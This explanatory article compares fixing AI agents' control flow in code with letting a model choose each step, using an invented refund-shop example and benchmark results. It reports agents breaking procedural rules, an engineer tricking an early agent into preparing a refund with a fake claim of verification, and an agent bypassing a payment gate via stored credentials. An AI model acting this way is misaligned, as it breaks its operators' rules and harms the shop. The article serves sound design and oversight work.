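# Fixing the control flow of AI agents in program code: what it guarantees, and what happens when the plan is wrong

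## How an agent chooses its next step, and what it means to fix that choice in a program

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task with several steps. In most agents, the model also picks the next step after each one and decides when the task is finished. In deterministic orchestration, ordinary program code picks the next step, and the model works only within the steps. Supporters argue that a program can guarantee things that an instruction to a model cannot, such as that no payment goes out before a manager approves it. Critics answer that for many tasks nobody can write down the right order of steps beforehand, because it depends on what the agent finds along the way.

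### The agent loop

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can lead to different outputs. On its own, the model only produces text, and it acts on the world through tool calls. The developer describes some functions to the model, such as searching a database, sending an email or running a command. The model writes the name of a function and its arguments in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text. The model needs this accumulated text at every turn to continue the task from the right point. The text must fit into the context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

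In an agent loop, the model reads the history so far, chooses one or more tool calls, receives the results and chooses again, until it writes a final answer instead of calling another tool.

The design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In its notation, the agent at time *t* has a context *cₜ* = (*o₁*, *a₁*, …, *oₜ₋₁*, *aₜ₋₁*, *oₜ*), made up of every observation and action so far, and draws its next action from a probability distribution π(*aₜ* | *cₜ*). *ReAct* added the option for the model to write "thoughts" among its actions. A thought doesn't change the outside world, but it is added to the context and so influences the next action. The model uses thoughts to split up the goal, track progress and handle exceptions, which a programmer would otherwise have had to code.

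The early results were mixed. On questions that require several Wikipedia passages, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. It gave the exact answer 27.4% of the time when it combined thoughts and actions, compared with 25.7% when it acted without thoughts and 29.4% when it reasoned without tools. On a text game set in a household and a simulated shopping site, the loop beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points, respectively, with only one or two worked examples. Yao and colleagues also noticed a failure specific to the loop, in which the model got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. In one variant, they fixed a small part of the control flow themselves, with a rule that stopped the loop after seven steps (five on a fact-checking task) and switched to another method.

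The model in those experiments is long out of date, but the loop is still in use. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks and found only one that was mainly about the loop itself; elsewhere, researchers assume it. They also distinguish the agent in a narrow sense, meaning the model and the prompting that turns its output into actions, from the harness, the software around it that runs tools, stores memory and handles retries. In those terms, the dispute over control flow is about how much of the choice of the next step should move from the agent to the harness.

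It is harder to tell how common the loop is in working software. A 2026 survey of 70 open-source agent projects classified about 60% of them as agent loops, 15% as event-driven, 10% as state machines (the code lists the phases of a task and the permitted moves between them), 5% as explicit graphs of steps, and 10% as mixtures of these patterns. The survey has a single author, who reports that two reviewers classified the projects independently and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

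The figure is less certain than it sounds. The author says the choice of projects was subjective. The published list also has 50 names under a heading that counts 41, and eight of the 50 appear again under another class. Removing those eight leaves 42, which is 60% of 70, so the headline figure still holds, but sorting projects into classes is clearly a matter of judgement. For example, the survey classes OpenHands, a coding agent, as event-driven, while Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, list it among the frameworks based on the ReAct loop.

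Project descriptions add to the uncertainty. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) also examined 70 public projects. AI agents helped navigate the code, and human researchers audited a sample of 15 projects. Several projects appeared to let agents spawn further agents to any depth, but their source code contained explicit limits. The loop is probably the most common design among open-source agents, and many loops probably run inside more fixed code than the label suggests.

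### Control flow in a refund agent

Control flow determines which steps happen in a run, in what order, under what conditions, and when the run stops. The three parts that matter most for agents are dependencies (which steps must finish before another may start), parallelism (which steps run at the same time), and recovery (what happens after a step fails).

An invented example makes the parts easier to see. A shop wants an agent to handle refund requests, and the work has six steps.

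| Step | Starts after | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | the request arrives | a tool call to the customer database |
| Look up the order | the request arrives | a tool call to the order database |
| Compute the refund | the order lookup | the model, from the order, the complaint and the returns policy |
| Seek approval | the refund computation | a manager |
| Pay | the identity check and the approval, both positive | a tool call to the payment service |
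| Notify the customer | the payment | the model writes a message and a tool sends it |

Suppose first that the shop builds this as an agent loop. The developer gives the model the tools and describes the procedure in the prompt. When the run goes well, it matches the table. But the dependencies exist only as sentences in the context, and nothing in the software prevents a payment call on the first turn. Six steps, each taken once, can occur in 720 different orders. The table allows four of them, because five of the steps form a chain and the identity check can go anywhere before the payment. A capable model will nearly always follow one of the four. It may also skip or repeat a step, which the 720 orders don't include.

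In the loop, the model also determines whether tool calls run in parallel. Many current models can request several calls in one turn, so the identity check and the order lookup may well run at the same time, but the same model may run them one after the other on the next request. This makes little difference in the refund case, where the manager is likely to be by far the slowest part. It would matter much more in a task with thirty independent searches.

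The model has the most discretion when it recovers from an error. Suppose the payment service times out. The model reads the error message and chooses what to do next: try again, check whether the payment went through, ask a colleague, or tell the customer that all is well. Trying again makes sense if the first payment failed, but if it went through and only the confirmation was lost, the shop pays twice. A payment is a side effect, meaning a change that a step makes in the outside world, and a second attempt does not undo it.

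Now suppose that the shop writes the order down as a program:

```
start together:
    identity = verify_identity(customer)
    order    = look_up_order(customer)

when order is ready:
    refund = compute_refund(order, complaint)
when refund is ready:
    approval = ask_manager(refund)

when identity and approval are both positive:
    pay(customer, refund)
    notify(customer, refund)
```

The program calls the payment service only if a condition is met, and the model cannot change whether that condition applies. The first two steps always start together. To recover from failures, the developer would add rules for each step, such as a limit on retries for the lookups and a check of the payment record before anyone sends money again.

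Some designs fall in between. For example, a developer can keep the agent loop but make the payment tool reject any call without a recorded approval. This moves one dependency from the prompt into code, while the model still chooses everything else.

### What stays the same from run to run

"Deterministic" here describes the order of the steps, not what the model writes. Lwin and Kumar (2026) give the clearest definition in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They built a system that translates programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. Under deterministic orchestration, given the same inputs, settings and system state, the system calls the same tools in the same order and under the same conditions on every run, though the translated code may differ. In the version they compared it with, the model selects the tools, orders them,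 picks a repair strategy after a failure and decides when to stop.

Lwin and Kumar also state that identical inputs and settings produce identical sequences of tool calls. This stronger claim does not quite follow, because their program branches on facts such as whether any files changed, which can depend on what the model wrote. It is safer to say that the same inputs *and the same step results* always lead to the same next step. Even that is not true of an agent loop, which samples the next step from π(*aₜ* | *cₜ*).

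Two customers send the refund agent the same complaint about the same product. In one run the model reads the returns policy generously and computes a refund of $45; in the other it computes $30. The manager approves the $30 and turns down the $45, so only one customer gets money, although the program behaved the same way both times. Fixing the control flow does not make the model compute the same refund each time. A developer who wants consistent refunds has to work on that computation, perhaps by writing the returns policy as code too.

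### Safety in the formal sense

Most of the guarantees that people claim for fixed control flow are safety properties, a term from program verification. A safety property states that some bad event never happens in any run of a program, while a liveness property states that some good event eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced both terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), a paper on programs whose parts run at the same time.

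"The agent never pays before a manager has approved" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a specific moment and nothing later in the run can repair it. "Every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. An unfinished run can't violate it, since the answer might still come. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because "every customer gets an answer within three days" is violated as soon as three days pass without an answer.

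Safety and liveness also require different proofs. Proving safety means finding a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving liveness means showing that the run keeps making progress towards the good event, for instance because some quantity such as the number of remaining steps keeps shrinking.

The refund program has the safety property about approval. A reader can establish this from the code alone, without knowing what the model will write, provided that no other step can reach the payment service. An agent that did nothing would also satisfy this property. The program lacks the liveness property, because the notification waits for the payment. If the manager says no, the payment never starts and the customer hears nothing, which is bad service even though every step kept its place in the order.

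Ordering rules constrain when a payment may happen, but they don't guarantee safety in the everyday sense of freedom from harm. The program can still pay a thief who passed the identity check, or pay ten times the right amount because a tired manager clicked "approve". Whether a payment is a good idea depends on the work inside the steps, and the model or the manager still does much of that work.

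### Who should hold the control flow

There are four main positions in the argument. Qi and colleagues hold that developers should write the control flow as ordinary code and call the model only where a task needs reasoning or text. A second view is that the model should draw up the plan once, as a graph of steps and dependencies, and a fixed scheduler should then run each step as soon as the steps it depends on have finished. A third group cares less about who wrote the plan and wants software to check it against stated rules before any of it runs. The opposing view is that the model should decide as it goes, because in open-ended work the right next step depends on results that nobody has seen yet. Qi and colleagues partly agree with this view, accepting that exploratory tasks with no known structure may be better off with the model in charge.

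## The view that developers should write the control flow

Qi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of work. Looping, branching, sequencing and error handling have exact correct answers, and a programming language carries them out as written. Summarizing a document or judging a complaint has no single correct answer, and a language model is useful for such tasks because it can handle inputs that nobody planned for. In an agent loop, the model does both kinds of work. It samples the next step even when everybody knows what that step should be, which Qi and colleagues call a category error. They argue that a better model will choose the wrong step less often but still can't guarantee the right one.

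Their example is an agent that has to fetch eight web pages, summarize each one and write a report. In an agent loop, the model decides at every turn which page to fetch, whether to summarize now or fetch more, and when to start the report. It may fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth, or begin the report too early. A program for the same task takes a few lines:

```
for page in pages:
    text = fetch(page)
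    summaries.append(model("Summarize this page", text))
report = model("Write a report", summaries)
```

The model still writes the summaries and the report, but nothing it writes can make the loop skip page five.

Qi and colleagues give no error rate for this example, and a current model would rarely lose count of eight pages. The phrase "category error" doesn't settle the matter either, because fallible workers can do tasks that have exact answers. Banks let clerks count cash, for example, and this works because clerks seldom miscount and somebody checks the till. A program can also be wrong. If the developer leaves a page off the list, the loop skips that page every time. The case for the program therefore depends on what it can guarantee and how often the model would go wrong without it.

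### From an enforced order to a guarantee

The argument about guarantees has three premises:

1. The rule concerns only the order of the steps, or the conditions under which a step may start.
2. The runtime, meaning the software that executes the program, starts a step only when the rule allows it, whatever the model has written.
3. The step cannot happen by any other route.

If all three are true, the rule holds in every run and not merely in most.

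"No payment without approval" satisfies the first premise because it sets a condition on one step. The refund program satisfies the second because its payment branch waits for the manager's recorded answer. The payment doesn't start even if the model writes "the manager has already approved this", so nobody has to estimate how likely the model is to write that. If the rule were only in a prompt, developers would have to rely on such an estimate. If the model followed the rule in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, a shop with a million refund requests a year would still make about a hundred unapproved payments.

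*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) contains a proof of this kind. The proof covers every sequence of actions an agent might propose, however the model behaves, but it assumes that the monitor intercepts the actions and correctly works out what each one does. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) likewise limit the guarantee to actions that pass through the check, and add that the check is only as good as its rules. If the refund agent can also run commands on a machine that stores the password for the payment service, the third premise is false, because the agent could use the password to issue refunds without going through the branch in the program.

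The rule also has to tie the approval to a particular refund. Otherwise the manager could approve $30 and the shop could pay $300 without breaking any rule. The refund program avoids this by passing the same value to the manager and the payment service.

The first premise is false for many rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Software can check exactly whether a recipient is on the list, but a fallible classifier has to judge whether the text contains personal data, so the rule is only as reliable as the classifier.

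### How often models break rules in a prompt

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested customer-service agents on rules such as confirming a user's identity before opening an order. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% for following the rules and GPT-5 scored 83.7%. The researchers then added software that checked each proposed tool call against the earlier calls and made the model try again if the call broke a rule. Both models then scored 100%, which was guaranteed because the test measured the same rules that the software enforced. Both also completed slightly more tasks, which is a more informative result.

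Those models are now a year old, but the same problem appears in newer tests. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, the agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those 921 they broke a procedural rule, and in 164 they lacked a permission they needed. The share of successful runs with a broken rule rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest. Some violations matter much less than a missing permission. In *Soteria* (2026), an agent without enforcement broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks, but one of the rules was to look at existing files before writing a new one, and breaking that rule is often harmless.

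Qi and colleagues expect compliance to worsen as the number of rules grows, and describe a coding agent with more than twenty rules in its instructions. Experiments on written answers suggest the same. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that all 15 models tested were reliable only up to five or six simultaneous constraints. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing a short essay under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, almost no answer was free of violations, according to *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Most of the rules in these experiments concern the wording of a single text, such as a required first word, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether models follow rules on the order of actions.

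### What a full program adds to a gate

So far the argument supports enforcing the order of steps outside the model. It doesn't show that developers should write the whole control flow, because a gate, such as a payment tool that rejects unapproved calls, gives the same guarantee inside an agent loop.

Such a gate checks the actions so far and the next proposed action, which it can allow, block or replace. It should stop every violation and never interfere with a run that follows the rule. Ray proved that, if the gate can check the relevant facts without error, it can do this for safety properties whose violations it can detect from the actions so far, and for no other rules. It does so by blocking any action that would complete a violation, which works for every sequence of actions a model could propose.

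A gate can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." It can't reverse a payment that has gone out or make the model send the confirmation. Blocking the payment as a precaution would also stop the runs in which the model would have sent one. The refund program calls the notification step itself after the payment, so the message goes out as long as the program keeps running and the step works.

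Agents often omit required tool calls. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks with written procedures, and 76% of the failed checks were due to a tool call that the agent never made. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), models reached between 31% and 49% of their correct answers without making any of the prescribed verification calls, in a task modelled on checking business customers. The figure for a frontier model was 48%. A gate could hold back the answer until the verification calls have run, but the model would still have to request them, whereas a program runs them itself.

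### Small errors over many steps

Qi and colleagues also argue that sampled control gets less reliable as tasks get longer. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a run succeeds only when all *n* steps do, the run succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
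| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist Yann LeCun popularized the argument in 2023, applying it to the pieces of text in a model's answer. The same formula also implies that a model with a tenth of the errors can handle tasks about ten times as long. Success drops to one half after ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is 69 steps when each step succeeds 99% of the time and 693 when each succeeds 99.9% of the time.

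Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the formula assumes the chance of an error stays the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Their experiment contradicts the first assumption. They gave models a number for each word in a list and asked for a running total as words came in. When they planted errors in the earlier answers, the models made more errors later, and larger models were no less affected. Such errors would compound faster than the formula predicts. Models that reason before answering largely escaped the effect.

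*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on single tasks with simulated web services and on chains of up to 20 such tasks. Multiplying the single-task success rates predicted that 41% of the longest chains would succeed, but 74% did. Part of the gap comes from the grading, since a chain only had to pass the last task and the earlier checks that task depended on. Wan and colleagues also point out that a model that handles the early tasks in a chain tends to handle the later ones, so failures cluster in certain chains.

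In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord modelled agents' failures as having a constant rate, like radioactive decay. Ord dropped that assumption in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because an analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that the failure rate fell during a task for every AI model in the data. For an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, a constant rate predicts 0.1% success on ten-hour tasks, whereas Hamilton's typical estimate is about 6%. For six-minute tasks, the constant rate predicts 93% and Hamilton's estimate is 84%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern even if the rate were constant within each task.

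Repairing errors matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of being ruined. About one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, about six in ten survive. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that a million-step task can be finished with no errors remaining when it is cut into the smallest possible steps and errors are corrected along the way.

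Chen and colleagues seem right to treat independent compounding as a useful baseline rather than an established law. Longer tasks fail more often, but the formula predicts poorly how much more often.

Even where the formula holds, fixing the control flow removes only the errors in choosing the next step. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each one the model chooses the right step 99.9% of the time and does the work inside it correctly 99% of the time. The agent loop then succeeds in 33% of runs and the program in 37%. If the two rates are swapped, the loop still succeeds in 33% of runs, but the program succeeds in 90%. The program therefore raises the success rate greatly only when most of the model's mistakes are about what to do next. The guarantee about payments doesn't depend on any of these rates.

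### A context that follows the call tree

In an agent loop, the context grows with every step. Qi and colleagues instead manage context with a rule taken from ordinary function calls. When one function calls another, it waits for the result, so at any moment the waiting functions form a chain from the main program to the running call. A model call receives the full context of the functions in its own chain. Once a call returns, a short summary replaces everything that happened inside it.

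In the earlier example of eight web pages, suppose each page has 4,000 words and each summary has 100. If an agent loop fetches and summarizes the pages in turn, the model's context contains all eight pages and seven summaries, or 32,700 words, when it summarizes the last page. Under the call-tree rule, the context contains only the last page and the seven earlier summaries, or 4,700 words.

Qi and colleagues say that the depth of the calls, not the number of steps, limits the length of the context. This is true only if no function makes too many calls, because each finished call adds a summary to the context of later ones. If one loop handled 800 pages, the last call's context would include almost 80,000 words of summaries. A developer can avoid this by handling the pages in batches, each inside its own function, or by not passing earlier summaries to later calls.

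The smaller context makes the agent easier to check. Every model call has a name, a definite input and a definite result. A developer can replace the model's reply with a fixed text and test whether the rest of the function handles it correctly. When the report contains a mistake about page three, the developer can look at that page and its summary instead of searching a fifty-turn transcript. The harness keeps the full record, so developers can still replay a run.

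The drawback is that a summary may omit something a later step needs. A model given only its own part of the work also can't compare it with the rest. *One Step at a Time* measured this drawback in an agent that received a procedure one step at a time. The accuracy of capable models fell slightly, and the agent did worse where choosing the right branch required looking ahead.

### Branching on a model's answer

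A program doesn't have to ignore the model when it chooses what to do next. The shop could have the model sort complaints and let the program act on the result:

```
kind = model("Is this damaged, late or other?", complaint)

if kind == "damaged":
    refund = full_price(order)
elif kind == "late":
    refund = shipping_cost(order)
else:
    refund = ask_colleague(order)
```

The model's answer selects one of the branches that the developer wrote, and the program passes the request to a colleague if the answer is unexpected. If every branch continues to the manager's approval, the rule about payments holds even if the model sorts a request wrongly, though the customer may still get the wrong refund. In general, the program guarantees only what is true on every branch that the model could select.

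Qi and colleagues apply this view even to open-ended jobs, such as looking for security problems in code. For these, they suggest putting an agent loop inside a program. The program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, and the model decides what to do at each step. The developer can be sure that the loop will end within the maximum number of steps, provided each step ends, but not that the steps will come in a sensible order.

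They even let a model write new functions. If a function passes its tests, the program adopts it and runs it like any other code. The developer then no longer writes all of the control flow, and the only guarantees for the new code come from the tests and any outer checks it can't bypass.

### Two systems in use

Salesforce, a company that sells business software, builds agents on similar lines. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui describes a test in which an engineer tried to get a refund from an early agent by typing "my very valid and very verified email". The model accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. In the later design, each task is a node in a graph, and the agent can move from the identity check to the refund only when a verification function returns success. The model can still choose how to ask a customer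 for an order number, but it cannot influence whether the check has passed. According to Salesforce's documentation, developers write a script and have no direct access to the components that run the agent.

This is the vendor's account of its product, and Mui gives no figures for wrongful refunds before and after the change. The graph guarantees only that the function returned success. If the function only looked up whether an email address belonged to a customer, a thief who knew the address would pass.

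Bernstein, a tool that coordinates coding agents, uses ordinary code for scheduling. Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration* describes an earlier system in which a model managed 12 agents. Over about 47 hours, only around three of them did real work, and the manager repeatedly stopped assigning tasks until a person stepped in, despite 350 lines of instructions against this. In Bernstein, code picks tasks by priority, starts an agent for each batch, and checks results by running tests or looking for the expected files. The scheduling loop never uses a model, though models can optionally be used in three other places, such as splitting a goal into tasks.

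The developers call their evidence an anecdote and have published no raw data. They replaced long-running agents with short-lived ones at the same time, so the change of manager may not explain all of the improvement. They acknowledge that somebody has to define the tasks clearly in advance and that the scheduler can't detect on its own that a plan was wrong.

### Tasks whose structure is known

Qi and colleagues similarly limit their claim to tasks with a known structure. They include the computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, on which their own agent scored 86.8%, but not brainstorming or research without known stages.

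Often people know only part of the structure. A company that wants a market study can't say which searches will be useful, but it may know that a lawyer has to read the study before the company releases it. A developer can write that condition into the program and leave the searches to the model, and the argument from enforced order still applies to the condition. It is less clear what the developer should write when each request has a clear structure but no two requests have the same one.

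## The view that the model should plan once and a fixed scheduler should run the plan

When every request has a clear structure but no two requests share one, a developer can't write the program in advance. A model could instead write a plan when each request arrives and have ordinary code run it. The model would still decide the order of the steps, but only once, before any of them run.

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. A model planned a graph of tool calls, and a separate component started them in parallel as they became ready. The system ran up to 3.7 times faster than a ReAct loop. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the view, through a design called Graph Harness. It also contains the survey in which about 60% of agent projects were loops. Wei has proposed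 an experiment with seven groups but has published no implementation or results, so for now the design is supported only by its reasoning.

### The ready set

Wei describes any system that runs an agent's steps as a tuple (*S*, *U*, *P*, *O*, *Δ*):

- *S* records the state of every step, such as pending, ready, running, executed or failed.
- *U* gives the ready set, the steps whose dependencies are all satisfied and which may start now.
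- *P* is the scheduling policy, which picks a step from the ready set.
- *O* lists the possible outcomes of a step: success, failure, retry or escalate.
- *Δ* updates the states after each outcome and works out the new ready set.

Let *V* be the set of steps and *E* the set of arrows between them, where an arrow (*u*, *v*) means that *u* must finish before *v* starts. Writing *sᵥ* for the state of step *v*, the ready set is

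*U*(*S*) = { *v* ∈ *V* : *sᵥ* = ready, and *sᵤ* = executed for every (*u*, *v*) ∈ *E* }.

In the refund example, the ready set initially contains the identity check and the order lookup, so the scheduler starts both. When the lookup finishes, the refund computation enters the set, even if the identity check is still running. The payment waits until both the identity check and the approval are done.

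In these terms, an agent loop has at most one ready step at a time, and a model call replaces the policy. The same history can then lead to different steps, so *P* is a relation, not a function. In Graph Harness, *P* is a function that ordinary code computes. In Wei's definition, the policy picks one step, but the scheduler in the worked example starts every ready step at once. The two are consistent if the scheduler keeps applying the policy until the ready set is empty.

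Such a scheduler can be simple and still do well. Wei cites a 1969 result by the mathematician Ronald Graham. With *m* identical workers, a scheduler that starts any ready step whenever a worker is free takes at most 2 − 1/*m* times as long as the best possible schedule.

To prove the bound, let *W* be the total work and *L* the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Whenever a worker is idle, every ready step is already running, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. Workers can therefore be idle during at most *L* of the run, and the whole run takes at most *L* + (*W* − *L*)/*m*. Every schedule takes at least *L* and at least *W*/*m*, so the bound follows. The proof holds however long each step takes and whether or not the scheduler knows this in advance, but it assumes that no step fails and that passing results along takes no time.

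With enough workers to start every ready step immediately, the run takes exactly *L*, and only changing the graph can shorten it. This supports taking the model out of scheduling, because a clever scheduler would help little. It also means that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the graph is right.

### Joins, plan versions and layers

A step with several incoming arrows needs a rule for when it may start, which Wei calls a join. Under an `all_of` join, the step waits until every predecessor has succeeded. Under an `any_of` join, one success is enough, and the runtime marks the other predecessors as skipped. If every predecessor fails, the join fails. The formula for the ready set covers only `all_of`, so "every" has to become "at least one" for `any_of`.

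The arrows carry no conditions, so a plan can't express the refund shop's program, which sorts complaints and treats each kind differently. The planner would have to put the sorting and the handling of each kind inside a single step, or wait for the sorting and then make a new plan. The design does allow for a manager's refusal, because a step with serious side effects can pause to let a person cancel it.

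A complete plan is another tuple, Π = (id, version, *V*, *E*, *σ*, *κ*). Here *σ* gives each step its configuration: the action, the rules for retrying it, and a level for how serious its side effects are. The output contract *κ* specifies what the whole plan must produce. Each step also has its own output contract and counts as executed only once its output meets that contract.

While a plan version is running, *V* and *E* cannot change, so the planner has to issue a new version to add a step or remove an arrow. Wei expects three benefits from this. First, a reader of the log can tell which plan governed each action, whereas in an agent loop the model may drop its plan partway through without leaving a record. Second, the states of the steps and the fixed arrows fully determine which steps are ready to run. Third, because the structure won't change during the run, software can check it beforehand.

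The commitment covers the steps and arrows but not the configuration, which includes the action. The recovery rules allow a change to a failing step's configuration within the same version, so two runs of version 1 could do different things at the same step. Wei asks for a permanent record of recovery actions, and an auditor would need that record as well as the version number.

A model usually writes the plan, too. If it leaves out the arrow from the approval to the payment, then on every run of that version the scheduler may pay before the manager has answered. The design guarantees that the run follows the plan, but it can't by itself guarantee that the plan follows the shop's rules. A program written by the shop's own developer might provide that guarantee.

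Graph Harness divides the work among three layers. The planner, which can be a model, a template or a mixture of the two, turns a request into a plan. The runtime executes the plan and reports failures, and the recovery layer chooses from a fixed, escalating series of responses, the last of which is to make a new plan. A running step has access to its inputs, earlier results and the remaining budget, but only the planner and the recovery layer can access the history of failures and old plans.

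Wei wants to keep past failures from distorting later work. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which models made more mistakes after seeing planted errors, gives this some support. The drawback is that a retried step has no information about why the first attempt failed, because that information can reach it only through a new plan version. In an agent loop, the model would read the error message.

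*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a related system that has been built. A model plans a graph and compiled code starts each tool call when its dependencies finish, but the graph isn't fixed, because further model calls can add steps during the run. The paper's example is a request for several checks on a computer, including its disk usage, its open network ports and known security holes in its operating system. The planner produced only one step, and later model calls added two more waves of steps to cover what was missing. The run still took 41.8 seconds, compared with 64.5 for an agent loop with parallel tool calls. Under Wei's rules, each of those two waves would have needed a new plan version. KAIJU was slower than the loop on simple requests because it had to plan first.

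### A bug fix in six rounds

Wei traces a ten-step task through the scheduler. The agent has to fix a login bug in a Python project and update the documentation. It doesn't know which of two patches will work, so the plan includes both.

| Round | Ready set | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for login files, search for helper files | 2 | both succeed |
| 2 | read the login file, read the helper file | 2 | both succeed |
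| 3 | analyze the cause | 1 | succeeds |
| 4 | patch A, patch B, update the documentation | 3 | patch A fails, the others succeed |
| 5 | run the tests | 1 | succeeds |
| 6 | write the report | 1 | succeeds |

The analysis waits for both reads, the tests wait for either patch, and the report waits for both the tests and the documentation. Three of the six rounds in the trace run steps in parallel, although Wei writes that four do.

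The longest chain has six steps, so the plan needs at least six rounds. If every step took equally long, two workers would be enough to finish in six, because the documentation update could run alongside the tests. A real scheduler also doesn't need to work in rounds, so it could start the tests as soon as patch B was done, even if the documentation was unfinished.

Wei compares these six rounds with 11 turns for an agent loop, which makes the graph look better than it should. The loop in the comparison calls one tool per turn, although current models can request several. It is also less lucky, because its first patch fails the tests and it has to write and test a second. In the graph's run, patch A fails with a temporary error, of the kind a network timeout might cause, and patch B then passes the tests first time. A loop that requested independent calls together could finish in eight turns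 even with the failed test run, and in six without it.

Suppose that patch A is complete but wrong, as it was in the loop. A patch counts as executed when it passes its own output contract, and the tests come after the join. Unless the contract includes the tests, the join selects whichever patch is finished first, whether or not it works. If that is patch A, the runtime skips patch B and the tests fail. The runtime can't go back to patch B, because a skipped step stays skipped for the rest of that plan version. Recovery therefore requires a new plan, whereas the loop needed two more turns. A better plan would test each patch in its own branch and put the join after the tests.

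### Parallel calls that the model chooses

Parallelism alone doesn't distinguish a graph from an agent loop, because a loop can also call tools in parallel. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the model determines by default how many tools to use in a turn. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* describes parallel calls as the default in its models since Claude 4 when a request benefits from several tools. Wei accepts this and classifies agents that make parallel calls as parallel loops.

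In a loop, the model chooses which steps to run in parallel at every turn, whereas in a graph, code works this out from the arrows. If two steps are ready at the same time, the scheduler starts them together on every run of that plan version.

The arrows also stop steps from running at the same time, which matters more when the steps have side effects. Anthropic leaves the order of execution to the developer and suggests running read-only calls together and calls with side effects one at a time. A model may put two calls in the same turn even though one depends on the other. If the dependent call fails because it ran too early, the developer returns the error and the model tries again on the next turn.

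This works well for a file that doesn't exist yet, but it would not help the refund shop. If the model requests the approval and the payment in the same turn, and the developer's code runs both at once, nothing causes the payment service to reject the call, so no error comes back and the money has already been sent. Either an arrow from the approval to the payment or a gate in front of the payment tool would prevent this.

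But a model drew the arrows, and it may draw different ones if given the same request again. If it puts two independent searches in sequence, the scheduler will run them in sequence. Wei acknowledges that a plan without parallel branches runs no faster than a loop, which leaves the limits on recovery, the record of plan versions and the separate contexts as its advantages. Wei roughly estimates from the survey of 70 projects that 30–40% of agent tasks have some natural parallelism. On that estimate, the reason to use Graph Harness for most tasks would be control rather than speed.

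### Two patches in the same file

Wei leaves out competitive parallelism (`first_of`), which starts several approaches at once, keeps the first to succeed and cancels the rest. One reason is that a step cancelled halfway may leave something behind that needs undoing. Another is that a slower approach might have produced a better result.

Yet the definition of `any_of` allows almost exactly this. The runtime starts all the candidates, lets the next step start after the first success, and marks the others as skipped even if they are still running. The main difference between the formal definitions is that the first candidate to finish would decide a `first_of` join even if it failed.

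It is also unclear what happens to a candidate that is still running when another one wins. By the definition, it becomes skipped, but the table of permitted state changes has no move from running to skipped, and in a later passage every candidate runs to the end. Neither behavior is safe if the patches edit the same file.

Suppose both patches change `auth.py` and patch B finishes first. If the runtime stops patch A halfway, some of A's edits remain in the file, mixed with B's, and the tests run on code that no one intended. If patch A continues, it may overwrite B's work during or after the tests, so the tests could pass on a version of the file that no longer exists. Patch A's failure in Wei's trace may also cause problems, because a step can write some of its changes before it fails. Marking the step as skipped changes its state in the scheduler but doesn't undo those changes.

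The join also makes the run depend on timing. Patches A and B may each have the same text on Monday and Tuesday, but if A arrives first on Monday and B arrives first on Tuesday, the agent tests different code. The same step results then lead to the same next step only if their order of arrival counts as part of the results.

Graph Harness has a rule that should prevent the collision. Operations with serious side effects may not run speculatively in parallel, and a check before the run rejects any plan that breaks this rule. Wei's examples of such operations include writes, and a patch is a write. If the planner gives the two patches a high side-effect level, the check rejects Wei's own example. But the planner could give them a low level, perhaps because version control makes edits easy to reverse, and then the rule wouldn't prevent the collision. Wei doesn't specify what counts as a high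 level.

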